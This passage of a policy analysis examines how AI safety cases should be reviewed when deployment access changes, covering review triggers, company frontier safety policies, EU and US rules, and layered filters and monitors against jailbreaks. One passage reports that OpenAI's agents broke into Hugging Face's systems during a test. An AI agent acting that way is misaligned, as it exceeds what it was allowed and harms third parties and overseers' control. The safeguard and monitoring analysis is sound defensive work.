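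Regular reassessment will find some changes in access late. If a developer repeats its tests every six months and opens a fine-tuning service the day after a round of tests, it will be relying on the old results for almost six months. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) suggests testing again after significant changes to a deployed system, such as new tools, fine-tuning for a specific field, a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) or a new fine-tuning API. It also lists outside events, including new agent frameworks and new ways around safeguards. AISI presented these as ideas for discussion, but they can easily be made into triggers for review between scheduled tests because most of them are changes a developer knowingly makes.

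Buhl and colleagues likewise allow updates at regular intervals, in response to triggers, or both. They add that the developer should track the figures its claims rely on. If the case estimates that refusal training works at a certain rate, someone should measure the actual rate after launch.

The theft of weights needs a separate trigger, since AISI's principles leave out security measures against it.

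### Tracing a change through an argument

After a trigger alerts the developer to a change, somebody has to work out which claims the change affects. Safety engineers have studied this problem for decades. Drawing on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, Kelly and McDermid found in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001) that minor changes, such as a small shift in an operator's role, could seriously affect an argument. They also found that many safety cases did not record the assumptions needed to notice this. They cite a 1997 British defence standard that required engineers to check "any amendments to the deployment of the system" against the case's assumptions.

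Their method has five steps. The engineer recognises a challenge to the case, marks the exact item in the argument it affects, and follows the links from that item to see what else might fail. The engineer then chooses a repair and works down from the highest damaged claim until the evidence supports the argument again. A repair can damage other parts of the case, so the engineer must trace its effects in the same way.

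A problem with a piece of evidence mainly affects the claims above it that rely on it. A change in context also affects the claims below, because every claim beneath a context statement inherits it. Most access assumptions are context, so if an author attaches "people can use the model only through our app" to the top claim, a new API puts the whole case in question. It therefore helps to split the description of access into separate statements and attach each one to the claims that use it.

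Kelly and McDermid made their rules deliberately pessimistic, so that the engineer considers every claim that might be affected and then dismisses the ones that are not. They recommend writing down the reason for each dismissal. This is a good habit for AI developers too, because a wrong "no impact" decision is hard to find later if nobody recorded it.

Kelly and McDermid give an example of an argument that survived a change. The safety case for a nuclear reactor's control system included the claim that the system would respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then found a flaw in the tool used for the analysis. The claim still had support because the test result did not depend on the tool and was well under the limit. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone, which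 absorbs an impact before it reaches the passengers, and buffers serve the same purpose in an AI safety case.

However, Kelly and McDermid warn that one piece of evidence may depend on another without a link in the safety case to show it. The safeguards template by Clymer and colleagues has a dependency of this kind, because the developer uses a mathematical "uplift model" to calculate the risk from the red-team results. If a change makes those results obsolete, the uplift model's output is obsolete too, even if nobody has changed the model.

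Software gives limited help with access changes, which are mostly changes in contextual assumptions. Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, in *Safety Case Maintenance*, reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 that described 26 methods for keeping safety cases up to date. Fifteen methods found only the items a change affected directly, without following the effects through the argument. To the reviewers' knowledge, none handled a change in contextual assumptions, so an engineer had to check by hand every part of the argument that depended on the changed assumption.

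Cârlan and colleagues note that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires maintenance of the safety case when the intended operating environment changes. Vehicle engineers call the conditions a self-driving car is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, its operational design domain. An access statement can similarly set out the conditions an AI model is designed for, but it is harder to enforce. A car can carry a rain sensor and pull over in a storm, while a model normally cannot detect whether the output filter is running or who has bought access through a reseller, so people and software around the model have to check.

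*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) raises a broader objection to borrowing these methods, which is that they rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, all of which generative and agentic AI lacks. This is a serious problem for predicting what a model will do, but less of one for access, because the developer of a hosted model decides which tools to connect and which customers to admit, and can keep an exact list of both.

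### Four choices in designing a trigger

#### Bright lines or judgement

A bright line is a limit that leaves little room for interpretation, such as 10% of pre-training compute. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set two, requiring full testing after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of fine-tuning (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Such limits are easy to check, but a developer can stop just short of them, and they cover only changes that somebody foresaw.

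A judgement clause might require a review after "any change that could materially increase risk". This covers changes nobody foresaw, but somebody has to recognise such a change and be willing to report it. Goemans and colleagues point out that developers have strong incentives to avoid drastic responses such as taking a model offline. The same incentives make it tempting to decide that a change is immaterial.

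A developer can set clear limits for each dimension of access and add a general clause requiring a review whenever a change would make any sentence of the access statement false. Applying the clause takes some judgement, but much less than deciding whether a risk is "material". The clause also gives people a reason to write the statement carefully, because a vague sentence can remain true even after a change that should trigger a review.

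#### Before or after the change

A developer can review its own changes before it makes them, and a later review is of little use for changes it cannot undo, such as publishing weights. AISI estimated in 2024 that light, automated testing takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, that standard testing takes another one to two weeks, and that the most thorough testing can take several more. The decision to start building a feature is therefore a better trigger for review than its launch, when the safety team will face a fixed date and a finished product.

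Developers can review outside events only after they happen. Goemans and colleagues warn that a new kind of attack could cause harm faster than the developer can notice and respond, so triggers for such events should depend on early signals. Their template includes a revision protocol, appended to the case, that explains how to update the case when the context changes. It also includes a separate emergency protocol for taking the system offline quickly.

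Urgent changes that only tighten access, such as blocking a new jailbreak, can reasonably take effect before a review, because waiting would leave people exposed and evidence gathered under the looser rules usually still applies. But the developer should review the change soon afterwards, because a stricter filter might, for example, flag more accounts than staff can handle.

#### Sensitivity or false alarms

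Kelly and McDermid describe a buzzer that warned British train drivers when they passed a signal at danger. The safety argument assumed that drivers would react to it, but if it sounded more often than necessary, they could learn to cancel it by instinct and carry on. Triggers for review can fail in the same way. A team that has investigated twenty harmless alerts is likely to give the next one less attention.

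Simple arithmetic can help in choosing the limit. Suppose that 4% of harmful requests got past a model's filters in the original tests, and that the safety argument fails if the figure reaches 8%. Every week the developer tests the filters on 500 new harmful requests. If nothing has changed, about 20 will get through, but the number will vary by chance. With a limit of 4.5%, the trigger would fire by chance in about 28% of weeks, or 14 times a year. A limit of 6% would reduce that to about 1% of weeks, and would still catch a real rise to 8% in the first week about 94% of the time. The developer loses little by choosing the higher limit here, because 8% is far above the original 4%. If the argument failed at 5%, the developer would need a much larger weekly sample.

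The developer can also follow a sensitive trigger with a quick check. AISI tests in tiers this way, starting with quick automated tests and moving to expert red teaming only if they produce something concerning or surprising. The quick tests may miss a problem that the thorough ones would have found, which AISI acknowledges as an open question.

Cârlan and colleagues suggest that a safety case should record how sensitive it is to particular changes. For AI, this would mean stating the value at which each claim fails (8% in the example) next to the value at which a review starts. Few safety cases could include the failure value for every claim today, but even a rough figure would show reviewers which assumptions have almost no margin.

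#### Single changes or their sum

Small changes can together invalidate a safety case even if each one stays within the limit. Suppose the 4% comes from two filters that each miss 20% of harmful requests, independently of each other. One team relaxes the input filter so that it misses 29%, and calculates that 5.8% of harmful requests will now get past both filters, which is below the 6% limit. Another team relaxes the output filter by the same amount and also gets 5.8%, because it assumes the input filter still misses 20%. With both changes in place, the true figure is 8.4%, which is above the limit. It could be even higher, because a jailbreak that gets past one filter may well get past the other.

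To catch gradual drift, the developer should measure the whole system as it currently runs and compare it with the figures in the safety case. If each team compared its change only with the previous version, the system could keep drifting from those figures without triggering a review. Limits on training compute should also be cumulative, applying to the total used since the last full tests, because four rounds that each use 3% of the pre-training compute add up to 12%.

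Some changes, such as a longer context window, a higher message limit and a new group of users, cannot be added together because they have no common unit. A developer can instead count them and review the case after, say, five minor changes. An expiry date is useful as a last resort. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a case that is valid for two years, but a year or less would be more sensible for a product that changes every month.

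### A worked example

Suppose a company offers a chat model that could give serious help to an attacker if it had no safeguards. The service has no fine-tuning and no tools. It has input and output classifiers, and the company monitors accounts. The access statement might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> This safety case covers version 2 of the model as a text chat service on the company's own website and app. Anyone who verifies a phone number can open an account and send up to 200 messages a day. The company keeps every copy of the weights on its own servers and does not offer fine-tuning. The model has no tools, no network connection and no memory between conversations. One classifier screens every request, and another screens every answer before the user sees it. In tests, 4% of harmful requests got past both. Software flags accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers.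 Staff review each flag within 24 hours and can close the account. The company can withdraw the model within one hour. This case expires after 12 months.

The statement covers one way of offering the model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. A version for business customers would need its own statement and triggers.

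| What to observe | Limit | Who watches | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes by which people reach the model | Any route besides the website and app, or any account without a verified phone number | Head of product, when planning starts | Launch waits for a review |
| Copies of the weights | Any copy outside the company's servers | Security team | A planned transfer waits for a review; an unexplained copy starts the emergency protocol |
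| Training of the deployed model | Any training by customers; the company's own training once it totals 1% of pre-training compute, or any that could affect refusals | Head of training | The new version stays offline until a review |
| Tools, network and memory | Any of them switched on | Release engineers, through an automatic check of live settings | The release system blocks the change |
| Harmful requests that pass both classifiers | More than 6% in a weekly test, or any traffic that skips a classifier | Safeguards team | Same-day check, then a review unless the alarm was false |
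| Account flags | More than 5% still unread after 24 hours | Head of user safety | Extra staff at once; a review if the delay lasts two weeks |
| Time needed to withdraw the model | More than one hour in a quarterly drill | Operations team | Repair and a repeat drill within a week |
| Published jailbreaks and attack tools | Any that gets more than 6% of harmful requests past the classifiers | Red team | Urgent patch, then a review |

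The third column should name whoever would normally learn of the change first. Someone else should decide whether the case still holds, because the head of product has an interest in launching on time. If the fact is a software setting, an automatic check is better. British nuclear regulators have a similar rule for physical equipment. Kelly and McDermid report that operators must include in the maintenance schedule any inspection or test that the safety case relies on, so that it becomes part of somebody's ordinary work.

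The training limit is far below the 10% in Buhl and colleagues' sketch because this company relies on safeguards, including refusals that a small amount of training could weaken. The table also needs the general clause about false sentences to cover changes that aren't in any row. For instance, doubling the message limit to 400 a day would make a sentence in the statement false.

Suppose a phone maker wants to build the chat service into its handsets. It would manage its own customers and send all their requests through a single account. The first trigger applies as soon as the head of product starts planning the deal, and the reviewers trace the change through the argument. The claim that bans slow attackers down no longer holds, because the company could not ban one customer without closing the phone maker's account and cutting off all the others. The monitoring claim fails as well, because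 the company could not tell whether 50 suspicious requests came from one person or from 50.

The classifier claim probably still holds if every request still passes through both classifiers, but the reviewers should check whether the phone maker's customers write in languages the tests did not include. The capability tests are unaffected because the model is the same and still has no tools, and the reviewers record that reason. If the phone maker agreed to attach a separate identifier to each customer's requests, the company could monitor and block individuals again, but it would still need evidence of how easily a blocked customer could get a new identifier.

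## What company policies and laws require when access changes

Company policies and laws also contain triggers, but most respond to a new model rather than to new access to an existing one. To compare them, suppose a developer hosts a model and makes one of four changes without altering its weights. It removes a filter, lets customers fine-tune the model, publishes the weights, or connects the model to new tools. A useful rule would require the developer to review its safety argument, preferably before the change takes effect.

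By this test, OpenAI has the clearest company clause. It was adopted in April 2025 and names both fine-tuning and the release of weights. Anthropic's current policy allows the company to wait for a routine report to cover several of the four changes. Among the laws, the EU's code of practice covers the most, while the requirements in California's statute depend largely on whether the model itself has changed.

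### Anthropic's early limits on compute and time

The first version of Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required a full round of tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or three months of further improvements to a trained model. Effective compute accounts for the efficiency of algorithms as well as computing power, so tripling both increases it ninefold.

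These limits would have missed most of the four changes. Publishing weights or switching off a filter uses no training compute, and a customer's fine-tuning normally uses a negligible amount. The time limit would eventually have led to new tests, but these would mainly have measured what the model could do and would not have shown whether the remaining safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had pushed teams to run tests often rather than improve them. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic elicitation techniques. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track whether it followed them.

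The same 2024 version, 2.0, had a rule for the company's third "AI Safety Level", or ASL-3, that did depend on access. ASL-3 is a set of stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. If the general public could use a model, its safeguards had to pass intensive red-teaming. For internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted customers, Anthropic required a combination of access controls and monitoring. A developer following this rule could not rely on the evidence gathered for trusted customers when releasing a model to the public, because public release had to meet a different standard.

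Anthropic was also planning a tiered system in which it would vet partners, based on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their projects were, before adjusting its standard safeguards for them. A safety case would then have to rely on this vetting for part of the argument that the filters had previously supported.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, changed only a footnote about security, removing sophisticated insiders from the list of people the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that its main concern about weapons was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. By the same reasoning, a developer that switched off its own filters or published its weights would create the widespread unguarded use that Anthropic was worried about.

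### What Anthropic's current policy catches

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between these reports, two situations oblige it to publish a separate analysis of a single model:

- It publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
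- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

The first trigger depends on capability. It would not apply if Anthropic removed a filter or published the weights of a model it had already analysed, because neither change would make the model more capable. It might apply to new tools, but only if Anthropic assessed the model and its tools together and judged the combination significantly more capable. It is similarly unclear whether the trigger would cover fine-tuning, since customers would create the more capable versions after Anthropic began offering the service.

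The second trigger is about risk, so a change in access could more easily meet it. One of the policy's thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. An unchanged model could move towards that threshold if Anthropic connected it to more of the company's systems. It is less clear whether this would require an early analysis, because the trigger compares the model with models Anthropic has already analysed, which might include the same model with less access.

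A different clause covers safeguards described in a Risk Report. Anthropic must keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report. It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. The clause would apply to removing a filter, and probably to fine-tuning or publishing weights if either made the described safeguards less effective. But Anthropic can meet the reporting requirement after making the change.

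The delay could last months. A Risk Report may describe the company's practices as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Suppose a report published on 1 March covers practices up to 30 January, and Anthropic relaxes a filter on 31 January. The next report might not appear until 1 September, seven months after the change. Anthropic would have to mention a noteworthy change even if it had been temporary, but by then the period of higher risk could be over. Anthropic's promise to make a strong attempt to avoid a significant increase in risk also covers only lasting changes.

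Two other parts of version 3.4 could apply earlier when access changes. One is a pledge to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, which are meant to stop models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as the company's first "Constitutional Classifiers", which it trained using written rules about what the model may discuss. Switching the classifiers off for everyone would break this pledge. Publishing the weights would be hard to reconcile with it, since people could run the model without classifiers. Exempting trusted users would not break it, because the protections already include such exemptions.

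It is unclear how binding the pledge is. It appears in a table column headed "our plan as a company", which a footnote describes as an overview of commitments made elsewhere. Anthropic also reserves the right to change the specific measures as long as they remain at least as robust. A safety case that relies on the classifiers should therefore record how well they must work, not just cite the pledge.

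The other part concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, who must review major contracts such as deployment partnerships. That review would be a good time to notice that a phone maker or cloud platform was about to take over the relationship with customers, but it would not cover changes Anthropic made to its own product without signing a contract. The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions based on risk assessments, but the policy does not specify whether launching a fine-tuning service or relaxing a filter counts as such a decision.

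### Anthropic's reasons for flexibility

Anthropic argues for looser rules partly on practical grounds. It found that specific testing methods went out of date and that detailed lists of future safeguards were too rigid. Its first policy required a sixfold buffer between a model's current compute and the level at which it might become dangerous. Anthropic later concluded that it could not predict such margins confidently with its methods, so it relied on observations and rough predictions.

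The immaturity of evaluation science is a good reason not to put a precise number on how far a model is from a dangerous capability, but a much weaker reason to leave access out of the early triggers. A company knows when it has opened a fine-tuning service, even if evaluation methods are immature. A rule could require the company to review its safety case before opening one and still let it choose the best tests available at the time.

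Anthropic's second reason is competition. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

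Under Version 3.4, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It commits to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The company may also pause at other times and writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

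The argument from competition is stronger for some changes than for others. A company that holds back a new model for months could lose its competitive position. It would lose much less by delaying a fine-tuning service for two weeks to repeat the red-team tests, and customers could keep using the existing product in the meantime. Anthropic could reasonably refuse to promise a unilateral pause and still promise to review every major change in access before making it.

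Outsiders can check only some of this. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that meets the automated research threshold and also omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Employees may be better placed to notice an unannounced change, since at least 200 of them receive the unredacted reports. All staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

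### OpenAI's clause on deployment conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with access much more directly. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risk. One example is "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding significant new features, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply as a result.

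The clause explicitly names two of the four changes. New tools would normally count as a significant new feature. Removing a filter is not among the examples, but it clearly changes deployment conditions, and a report that relied on the filter would no longer apply. The word "significant" is the clause's weak point, because a team could relax a filter in several steps and judge each one too small to matter.

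Suppose OpenAI hosts a model with "High" capability in biology, meaning it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The report on safeguards might make three claims that the framework suggests: the model withholds harmful help even under jailbreaks, monitoring catches people who get past the refusals, and the people with access are trustworthy. If OpenAI opened fine-tuning to vetted laboratories, the third claim might still hold, but OpenAI would have to test the first again. If it published the weights, the second and third claims would fail, and the first would need evidence that the model would still refuse after retraining.

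OpenAI also adjusts its tests to the planned access. Under its framework, capability evaluations should approximate what an attacker could get from the model, for example by including fine-tuning if the company will release the weights. OpenAI ran malicious fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss for this reason. It treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower limit on what a model can do, and promises to watch for better techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed.

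If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model it has found to be below the High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. This rule makes sense for routine updates, but not for a model that customers can retrain, unless the original tests included fine-tuning.

The framework requires the review before deployment. Staff first run automated capability tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can ask for deeper tests, recommend deployment or propose stricter conditions. The chief executive or a chosen delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

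This arrangement assigns responsibility clearly but gives the advisory group little power of its own. The group does decide whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, so a product team unsure about a new feature should ask it. That only works if someone on the team recognises that the feature might matter.

If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it checks the information and reviews whether its safeguards are sufficient. This rule covers outside events such as a new jailbreak, but the review can only happen after the event. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. It can do this only if it judges that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announces the change, and remains more protective than the other company. A competitor's release could therefore lead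 OpenAI to relax a filter, and OpenAI would then need to revise its own safety case.

### The unfinished rewrite

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, during a test in July. As of late November 2026, the April 2025 text still appears to be the latest public version.

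OpenAI's old framework text is already out of date. Its highest capability threshold is "Critical", and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. For cybersecurity, it also planned to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI described stronger safeguards for Astra, but the public framework still had no Critical standard for outsiders to judge them by.

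In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed safety cases before large training runs, and the company was still developing a framework for them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages of access. Researchers first train and test a model in isolated environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally people outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage and assesses at each stage whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

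This makes wider access itself a trigger for review, and the review comes before access widens. But all four changes in our test could happen within the third stage, external deployment. For example, a model already available through an API remains externally deployed when customers gain the ability to fine-tune it. The 2025 clause is still more useful for such changes, and dropping it from the rewrite would be a loss.

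ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will also let more external evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models and safeguards from the inside. METR, for example, will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These evaluators may find that a safeguard has weakened, but the projects ITPro describes focus on training and alignment, so they don't replace a rule about product changes.

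### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's approach is closer to Anthropic's. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it assesses a new frontier model's risks for the first external deployment, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. New tools might count as a new capability. Removing a filter or publishing an existing model's weights would not, even though either could invalidate an argument that depended on safeguards.

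Meta says it applied its release criteria to Muse Spark Open before publishing the weights, which is the right order because publication cannot be undone. But the model was also newer than the one Meta assessed in April, so the example does not show whether Meta would have required a review if it had published the April weights unchanged.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". These duties still apply if the company releases the model as open source. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a company can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

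The code's Safety and Security chapter requires a company to write a Model Report for each covered model, explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. This justification is close to a safety case. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Possible causes include further training, additional tools, a material change in how people use the model or what systems it is part of, and serious incidents.

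This wording suits access changes well because it focuses on the justification. Removing a filter undermines a justification that relied on it, and letting people outside the company retrain the model undermines one that assumed they couldn't. The word "materially" leaves some room for judgement, but a company that has written down its access assumptions will find it harder to argue that breaking one of them is immaterial.

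A company that deliberately changes a model must complete the risk assessment and update the report before it puts the changed version on the market. When something else triggers the update, the company has a reasonable time after it learns of the problem. Retraining a model clearly falls under the stricter rule. A change to a filter is harder to classify, because a filter usually runs beside the model and a company might argue that the model itself has not changed. The safer reading is to treat any planned change in access like a change to the model, since the company can choose when to make it.

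OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how one signatory applies these duties. OpenAI promises to update its report if the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined, for example by further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, by uses or integrations that materially increase risk, or by a serious incident. It may also run quicker tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed.

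OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. Because publishing a model's weights does not change its capabilities, someone who looked only at the six-monthly check might wrongly conclude from the first exception that no update was due. The general duty would still apply, because the change in access could have undermined the justification.

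When OpenAI documents why a model's risks are acceptable, it must include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. This is the most useful part for someone drafting a safety case, because a developer could list its access triggers there. For a hosted model, these might include customer fine-tuning, copies of the weights outside the company, a network connection, and a rise in the share of harmful requests that get past the filters. The company would then have acknowledged in writing, before any of these happened, that its argument might fail if they did.

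The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work best on hosted models, while the duty to review before release matters more than any later order or penalty when a company publishes a model's weights.

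### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. They must also publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

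The central question is therefore whether the developer has modified the model. Heavy retraining would count. Relaxing a filter changes the product around the model, and a developer can publish the same weights it already hosted. Adding tools falls somewhere between retraining and these changes. A developer could define "substantial modification" broadly enough to cover all of them, but the statute leaves the first draft of that definition to the developer.

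SB 53 partly makes up for this by letting the state attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its own framework. A voluntary promise about access can become enforceable if the developer includes it in that framework. OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 is the Frontier Governance Framework, but the company's explicit clause about fine-tuning and weights is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. California would probably find it easier to enforce the clause if OpenAI copied it into the Frontier Governance Framework.

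OpenAI's two documents also define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes a material contribution to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A change in access could therefore undermine the legal report without undermining the company's own severe-harm argument, so reviewers need to check both.

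California sued OpenAI in November 2026, apparently over incidents rather than an outdated report. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested these allegations yet, but the suit suggests that a state may act after an incident even if nobody has established which disclosure rule a particular change in access should have triggered.

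New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovAI lists it with California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act as a law that drew on companies' own safety frameworks. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it brought it closer to California's approach, so it may not apply to a change in access that leaves the model unchanged.

### The clauses compared

A developer covered by several of these rules can follow the strictest one for each change. This means using OpenAI's list of deployment changes, applying the EU code's test of whether the justification still holds, and doing a review before the change wherever the developer controls the timing. The table assumes that the model's weights stay the same unless a row mentions retraining.

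| Clause | Changes it catches | Timing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025: tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or a fixed interval | None of the four directly; the interval eventually leads to new capability tests | After | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: separate analysis of one model | New tools, if they make a public model significantly more capable; possibly wider internal access | At public deployment, or within 30 days of the finding for internal models | Anthropic; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy |
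| Anthropic, version 3.4: changed safeguards | A removed filter; probably fine-tuning or published weights if they weaken described safeguards | Usually in the next Risk Report, up to about seven months later | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: contract review | Access through major partners | No stated deadline | Responsible Scaling Officer |
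| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Fine-tuning and published weights by name; significant new tools and removed filters by implication | Before deployment | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | New tools, if they add meaningful capabilities | With the later version's risk assessment | Google DeepMind |
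| EU code of practice | All four, if they materially undermine the justification | Before release for deliberate changes to the model; otherwise within a reasonable time | The developer first; the European Commission can enforce the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Substantial retraining; the other changes only if the developer's definition includes them | Before or at the same time as deployment | The developer sets the criteria; the attorney general can seek penalties |

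## When filters or monitoring are removed or relaxed

A developer can relax a filter in minutes, without retraining a model or launching a product, so this change is easy to overlook. Its effect on a safety case depends on what the filter contributed to the argument. Usually the filter contributed delay, because most safeguards slow attackers down rather than stop them for good. Clymer and colleagues describe a method for estimating risk from this delay. Developers can also use it to work out how much of the delay they can lose before the risk becomes unacceptable.

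### What each layer contributes

| Layer | What it does | What the safety case loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model itself declines harmful requests | The only protection on any route without a classifier |
| Input and output classifiers | Block harmful requests and answers at once, and log them | Real-time blocking, and the records that bans and patches rely on |
| Delayed monitoring | Staff or software review stored conversations | The claim that the developer notices misuse the other layers missed |
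| Account bans | Force repeat offenders to start again | The delay that the developer adds to its red-team results |
| Identity checks | Make a new account slow or risky to get | Most of the value of the bans |

Some of these layers depend on others. In Clymer and colleagues' template, the developer uses the classifiers' records to help decide which accounts to ban and which jailbreaks to patch. Switching off a classifier would therefore also weaken banning and patching, even though the policies for both would remain in force.

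The same thing can happen within a single filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a cybersecurity filter with two stages. A detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends anything related to hacking to a second, separately trained classifier. If Anthropic made the detector less sensitive, perhaps to reduce computing costs, the second classifier would receive fewer harmful requests and so block fewer, even though nobody had changed it.

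Other layers belong to the product around the model, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that an app gives its model. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests without its production classifiers. The model's answers were harmless 99.53% of the time on the company's own website, but only 94.67% of the time through an API with no system prompt. Harmful answers were about 11 times as common through the API. Anthropic graded strictly and counted some answers as harmful even though they discouraged the behaviour, so both failure rates may be overstated. Still, the gap shows that a company can lose a safeguard by selling the same model through another route.

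Delayed monitoring needs stored data. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic's previous pair of models came with a 30-day data retention period, meant to help catch new attacks and abuse spread over many requests. If a customer negotiated immediate deletion, its traffic would no longer get this delayed monitoring, even though every filter stayed on.

Monitoring can also vary between interfaces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that watches for unauthorised actions by the model and can pause a conversation. For some API requests, the monitor cannot link the steps into one history or pause the conversation automatically. A safety case should therefore state which monitors cover each interface and what they can do there.

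### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues define uplift as the extra harm that an assistant causes through one pathway:

U = R(post) − R(none)

R(post) is the expected yearly harm with the safeguarded assistant available, and R(none) is the expected harm without it. They calculate both in the same way:

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

- a is the expected number of attempts a year. An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.
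- D is the expected damage from one successful attempt.
- t is the time an attacker invests, and f(t) describes how common each amount of time is.
- p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t. It is p_none without the assistant, p_pre with the pre-mitigation assistant, and p_post with the safeguarded one.

The integral averages the success probability over the different amounts of time that attackers invest. The safeguards enter through one more equation:

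p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

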